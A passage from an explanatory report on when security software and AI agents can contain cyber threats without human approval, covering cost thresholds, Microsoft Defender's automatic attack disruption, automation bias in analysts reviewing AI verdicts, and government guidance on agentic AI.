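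The probability may also be wrong. A detector is calibrated if, for example, nine in ten of the alerts it rates at 90% are real. The small model that Canale trained for triage was far from calibrated, since it reported 0.9 on every answer. Suppose a detector reports 90% but only 30% of such alerts are real. Isolating the laptop is still the right choice, but isolating the login server is not, because the expected cost is $280,000 for acting and $180,000 for waiting. Calibration matters most for machines with high thresholds, which usually have the fewest past alerts to check it against.

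A third problem is that the rule assumes each alert is wrong or right independently of the others, but one faulty update can make the software wrong everywhere at once. Defender's false trojan signature matched certificates on almost every Windows computer. If a similar mistake isolated 5,000 laptops, the estimated cost under the rule would be $2.5 million. The real cost would be higher, because colleagues can cover for one person without a laptop but not for a whole company, and the IT staff would be offline too.

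Releasing detection updates in stages reduces this risk, as does capping automatic containments at, for example, 20 an hour and requiring a person to approve each one beyond that. The cap would also slow the response to real ransomware spreading through hundreds of machines, so reaching it should alert someone immediately, even at night.

### Microsoft's automatic attack disruption

Microsoft's Defender products include automatic attack disruption, a system that contains attacks without human approval. According to Appel, it is on by default once a customer has set up the products it depends on.

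According to Microsoft, Defender combines signals from computers, accounts, email and cloud applications into a single incident, identifies which machines and accounts the attacker controls, and contains them. Containment requires high confidence that the incident as a whole is an attack, such as ransomware in progress or payment fraud from a stolen mailbox. One suspicious file or address is not supposed to be enough. The models used include decision trees, neural networks and small language models.

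| Action | What it stops | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Contain device | Communication with the device | Work that needs no network |
| Isolate device (in preview) | Most of the device's network traffic, for a limited time | The link to Microsoft's security services |
| Contain user | The account's sign-ins, file access and connections on protected computers | The account's entry in the company's directory, which stays active |
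| Disable user | All use of the account | Nothing, until someone enables it again |

Staff see a yellow banner on the incident and a label on each contained machine or account. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains that they can release a device or enable a user from there. In Microsoft's small-business product, they can also find the action in a central history and choose "Undo". Undoing an action restores access but doesn't make up for the time people lost while it was in force.

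Customers can exempt accounts, devices and network addresses from automated containment. Microsoft advises against this because automated containment won't stop an intruder who takes over an exempt account. An emergency administrator account may still be worth exempting, because a false alarm that disabled every administrator could leave nobody able to undo the containment.

Microsoft reports a "confidence level of 99% or higher" for containment actions, based on data from real customers. It uses "confidence" to mean the precision of its detectors, so at least 99 of every 100 detections should concern real attacks. But Microsoft decides which detections were right, using machine-learning outputs, correlation between its own products and the judgement of its experts. Any errors shared by a detector and the models that grade it will not show up in the figure. Microsoft's overview gives no figure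 for recall, the share of real attacks that are detected.

Under the cost rule, a 99% confidence threshold is very strict. That much confidence would justify containment even if a wrongful disruption cost almost 99 times as much as a delay, and both invented examples require far less. Microsoft has a good reason to be strict, because the same detectors serve hospitals, shops and banks whose costs it doesn't know. But some attacks detected with 60% or 80% confidence then have to wait for a person's approval, although many customers would have wanted the software to act.

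An average also doesn't show how errors cluster. In 10,000 containments, 99% precision means 100 mistakes, which could affect 100 customers once each or a single customer 100 times in one morning. Microsoft tries to prevent such clusters by first running new detectors in audit mode, where they record detections without triggering containment, and then releasing them in stages. That would not have prevented the Entra lockouts of April 2025, when customers' own policies blocked accounts after false reports of leaked credentials. Those reports came from the software between two Microsoft systems, and a detector's precision does not measure that kind of error.

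### The case for acting alone

The most common argument for letting a machine contain a threat without human approval is speed. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), a cyber intelligence agency, accepts in its guidance on automated response that automation "matches the speed of malicious cyber actors who are using automated attack techniques". People who run security operations centres (SOCs) also cite the volume of alerts, and vendors such as Dropzone report from their surveys that most alerts go uninvestigated.

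Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC practitioners at 17 organisations about language models. One analyst thought a late response was riskier than a mistaken one. "If an account is accidentally locked, it's not a big deal", the analyst said, adding that an administrator could unlock it the next day. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees had already used a language model to automate part of incident response, including the handling of "impossible traveler" alerts, which fire when one account signs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time.

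Supporters of automation also point to the software's record. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, a 2025 paper on degrees of autonomy, describes analysts working with an AI assistant called CyberAlly. At first they checked everything it suggested, which the paper calls level 1. After it proved accurate at triage, they moved to level 2 and stepped in only when necessary.

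It is reasonable to let software contain threats without approval once it has a good record, but that record takes a long time to build. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of containments are wrong, a company needs about 300 correct ones in a row. It could reach that number within months for laptops, but would need 25 years for critical servers if it isolates one a month. The laptop record is weak evidence of how the software will perform on servers, where normal activity looks different. Once analysts stop checking the alerts that the software closes, the record also no longer includes the attacks it missed.

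### The case for approval

Another analyst in the interviews thought automated containment was too risky and doubted that it was feasible. The two analysts may disagree less than it seems, because they may have had different accounts in mind. An ordinary employee locked out until the next day loses one day's work, but locking the shared account that runs a warehouse can stop every delivery.

A SOC manager said that blocking a partner's domain or isolating a critical server, for example, "disrupts business". A security chief said that if a model's mistake let ransomware through, customers "won't care about fancy tech. They want accountability." That argument supports having a named person answer for the decision, but this can be the manager who sets and signs the policy, without approving each action.

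Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026), in *SENTINEL-RL*, argue that isolating hosts, blocking addresses and disabling accounts "directly impact business continuity", so free-form text from a language model should never trigger them. Their system makes no change to the network until a person clicks to approve it.

Most of these people have a stake in the answer. Microsoft sells automatic containment, and Dropzone sells agents that investigate alerts. Ten of the 25 interviewees work for firms that run SOCs for other companies. Those firms save labour by automating but can lose a customer over one bad mistake. Vallabhaneni and colleagues are university researchers presenting their own design. Government agencies sell nothing, but they would probably face more criticism for a disaster that followed their advice than for attacks that spread while someone waited for approval.

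### Milder actions

Software can often limit a threat without isolating the whole machine. It can remove an account's administrator rights while its owner keeps reading email, require the user to sign in again with a second check, or block one kind of traffic. Microsoft's "contain user" is one such step. Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Boosts Security with New AI Attack Disruption Capabilities* describes another, which adapts containment to a critical machine's role. Microsoft says this is meant to stop an attack from spreading through such machines without halting the work that depends on them.

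The threshold can be much lower for a milder action. Suppose the company blocks only administrators' remote connections to its login server, so staff can still sign in. A wrongful block costs $20,000, and a correct one avoids $450,000 of the $600,000 loss. The threshold for the block is therefore 20,000 / 470,000, or about 4%.

The option of a block also raises the probability needed to justify full isolation, which must now be compared with the block rather than with doing nothing. Isolation avoids another $150,000 if the attack is real and costs another $380,000 if it is not, so it is worthwhile only when p exceeds 380 / 530, or about 72%. Between 4% and 72%, the software should apply the block and call someone. Without the block, it would have had to do nothing below 40% and shut everyone out above it.

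Milder actions fail when the attacker can easily get around them, as would have been the case with the address blocks proposed in Koutidis and colleagues' live test. A partial block may also alert an intruder, who may then hurry. Time limits cap the damage from a false alarm that nobody notices, but if nobody looks at a real alarm before the limit runs out, the intruder regains access to the machine.

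### Testing a response on a model of the network

Before isolating a machine, software can test the action on a map of which machines and accounts on the network connect to which. It removes the machine from the map and checks which connections remain. If, for example, the payroll system can no longer reach its database, D is higher than it looked. If the intruder still has another route to the same data, L is close to zero, because isolation would gain nothing. Vallabhaneni and colleagues call guessing whether such a route exists "a massive operational risk", and they argue that a large network has too many connections for a language model to consider at once.

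The system keeps such a map in a database. When one machine makes more than 25 sign-ins within ten seconds, a model trained by reinforcement learning examines the part of the map around that machine and chooses what to investigate next. Ordinary software stops the model from giving a verdict until it has evidence from at least two sources. A language model then explains the recommendation to the analyst, and another checks whether it cites enough evidence.

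The two-source requirement is easy to implement, but it is sensible only if the sources are independent. In Microsoft's February 2026 mail incident, the quarantines and click alerts looked like separate evidence but came from the same wrong verdict.

Vallabhaneni and colleagues also test each version of the trained model on past scenarios left out of its training, and would let it run only after that test. This checks whether the model generally decides well, while the map test checks one isolation on one day. On labelled attacks in the Los Alamos sign-in records, the model reached a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.87. Canale found almost no attacks in the same records under a limit of ten false alarms a day. The two results are hard to compare, partly because precision depends on how many harmless cases a test includes.

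The map can mislead because it shows only recorded connections. A link that the accounts department uses once a quarter may be missing from a map built over two months, and the software would then classify cutting it as harmless.

### What reviewers do with a machine's verdict

SENTINEL-RL takes a median of 6.3 seconds to go from detection to human approval. That is fast enough for almost any attack, but it leaves the person little time to check the threat before approving.

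The risk is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research that separates two kinds of error. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, and an error of omission when they overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft AI agent that judges emails employees have reported as suspicious. Bono works for Microsoft, but the 167 security analysts in the experiment came from outside the company. Each analyst sorted 25 real emails into malicious and harmless. A control group worked without AI. A second group saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it considered malicious at the front of the queue. A third group got the emails in the same order without knowing why.

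The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono put two false verdicts in each queue and attributed them to the agent. One labelled a malicious email harmless, with a plausible justification borrowed from a harmless email, and the other labelled a harmless email malicious. The group that saw the verdicts knew that about 80% of the "malicious" verdicts and 95% of the "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

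| Agent's verdict | Analysts who made the same judgement, with the agent | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, wrong | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, correct | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrong | 46% | 17% |

When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, analysts who saw its verdict were almost three times as likely to miss the attack. They made this error of omission even though they knew the agent was sometimes wrong. The order of the queue may explain part of the effect, because the malicious email always sat among others that looked harmless, while the control group saw emails in random order.

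The agent's false alarms had no statistically significant effect. Bono concludes that analysts do not accept its "malicious" verdicts without checking, and they did spend about 50% longer on malicious emails than the control group. But about half of the analysts in each group called the harmless email malicious. The pay scheme encouraged this by awarding four points for correctly identifying a malicious email and one for a harmless email, so an analyst who maximised points would answer "malicious" whenever p exceeded 20%. The cost rule gives the same threshold if L is four times D.

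A reviewer who passes half of the false alarms is a weak safeguard against wrongful containment. Approving the isolation of a server is a different task from judging an email, and people may take more care over it. But if they did no better, waiting for their approval would prevent only 46% of wrongful isolations. In the original example, where full isolation is the only option, such poor review would lower the effective cost of acting alone from $400,000 to $184,000 and the threshold from 40% to about 23%, even though the automation would be no more accurate.

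Bono uses a similar argument to defend the product's current practice of closing emails it considers harmless without showing them to anyone. Bono sees little benefit in having analysts check these emails, because they would mostly agree with the product. The experiment's figures suggest a larger benefit. If 119 of 1,000 reported emails are malicious, as in Microsoft's sample, an agent with 80% precision and recall (close to what Microsoft measures internally) would clear about 881 emails, 24 of them malicious. Analysts who read all 881 would catch about 13 of the 24.

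That reading would take about 26 hours, or two hours for each attack found. (The paper gives its times per email in seconds, but they match its totals only if they are minutes.) Many companies would not spend two hours to find one more phishing email, but a bank might, and it would want to know that it has the choice.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment outside security in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels. They corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra effort, and when they thought well of AI. Rejecting a containment request usually takes more effort than approving it, because the analyst has to find out what else could explain the alert. An approval screen could at least avoid adding to this difference, for example by asking for a written reason whether the analyst approves or rejects the request.

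### What practitioners fear

The interviews by Thurner and colleagues are consistent with the experiment's results. Practitioners rated over-reliance the most serious of five risks, above invented facts and data leaks, mainly because it could let an attack through. One security chief described a change "from chasing ghosts to missed attacks", and earlier interview studies of SOCs had found more concern about false alarms.

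A SOC manager described how human review could lapse without anyone deciding to end it. People find that the model works, skip one review because that is easier, "and then they skip it again and again". A few interviewees admitted that they did not always check a model's output. They blamed time pressure, tiredness, growing familiarity and feeling less responsible for a decision shared with a machine.

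These are opinions, and the study did not measure whether SOCs now miss more attacks. The researchers themselves put over-reliance on the list of risks and defined it as reducing necessary oversight, which may have raised its rating. They also selected people with experience of language models, mostly in Western Europe. But the interviewees had little reason to invent their own lapses, which people usually under-report.

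Most of them wanted models to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. This sends reviewers more false alarms, and staff at 3CX dismissed a real alarm after getting used to false ones. An engineer suggested that over-reliance would not matter if models never made errors. As long as models still make some, rarer errors give reviewers less reason to stay alert, so reviewers may catch a smaller share of them even as the total number falls.

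Many interviewees hoped that explanations would help reviewers, but one engineer warned that a model can produce a persuasive explanation for a wrong answer. Research supports the warning. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easier than working it out alone. For example, a link to the log entry that shows a sign-in from abroad is much easier to check than three fluent paragraphs about the attacker's likely intentions.

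Asking people to decide before they see the machine's advice also reduces over-reliance. Doing this for every alert would use up the time a SOC had hoped to save, but the SOC could do it for a random sample of alerts and for those on its most important servers. It could also use Bono's method of adding a few known errors to the queue to measure how many its reviewers catch. There is little research to guide such choices. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few studies have tested how different ways of showing confidence affect analysts when one type of error does more harm than the other.

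### What official guidance asks for

In May 2025 the Australian Signals Directorate, with the US cybersecurity agency CISA and other partners, published guidance on SIEM systems and on software that runs automated responses from written playbooks. The agencies warn that badly configured software may mistake normal behaviour for an attack and disrupt services by isolating the source. They say automated response is usually unsuitable for organisations that have no SIEM, have only a new one, or lack an experienced security team. Automated response also requires developers who know how it would affect the company's own software, as well as lawyers or risk specialists. These are the people who can estimate D in the cost rule.

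On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) and five other agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance on AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) tells organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". It recommends human approval at set points, actions that staff can reverse, and autonomy that increases in steps and is reduced after failures. It suggests requiring several agents to agree on actions with moderate stakes, and a person to agree as well when the stakes are high. CyberScoop notes that the system's designers, not the agent, are supposed to decide which actions need approval.

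Read literally, this rules out a language-model agent that isolates a login server on its own. The 2025 guidance permits a playbook to isolate the same server when a rule matches, provided the organisation has configured it well. A false alarm would do the same damage in both cases. The agencies have some grounds for the distinction, because a playbook does the same thing every time and staff can read it in advance, whereas an agent may respond differently to two identical alerts. Microsoft's attack disruption falls between the two, since it relies on learned models but chooses from a short list of fixed actions.

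The 2026 guidance also recommends that agents stop and escalate to a person when they are uncertain. That is a safe default for an agent that pays invoices, but when an agent suspects that ransomware is spreading, stopping leads to the loss L if the attack is real. Applying milder containment while waiting for an answer would often be better than either stopping or full isolation.

The US standards institute NIST is writing more detailed advice. Its preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), lists automated lockdown among the opportunities for AI in defence. The incident response section is more cautious, with AI recommending containment steps and people reviewing and validating them. Staff pass any incident that the AI has misclassified to human analysts. Under the draft, containment plans should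 also cover the defenders' own AI and include a quick way to revoke a compromised agent's privileges.

NIST is still reviewing comments on the draft after three public working sessions in April and May 2026, according to the project's current page, *Cyber SI Profile*. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the US government's new term for AI.
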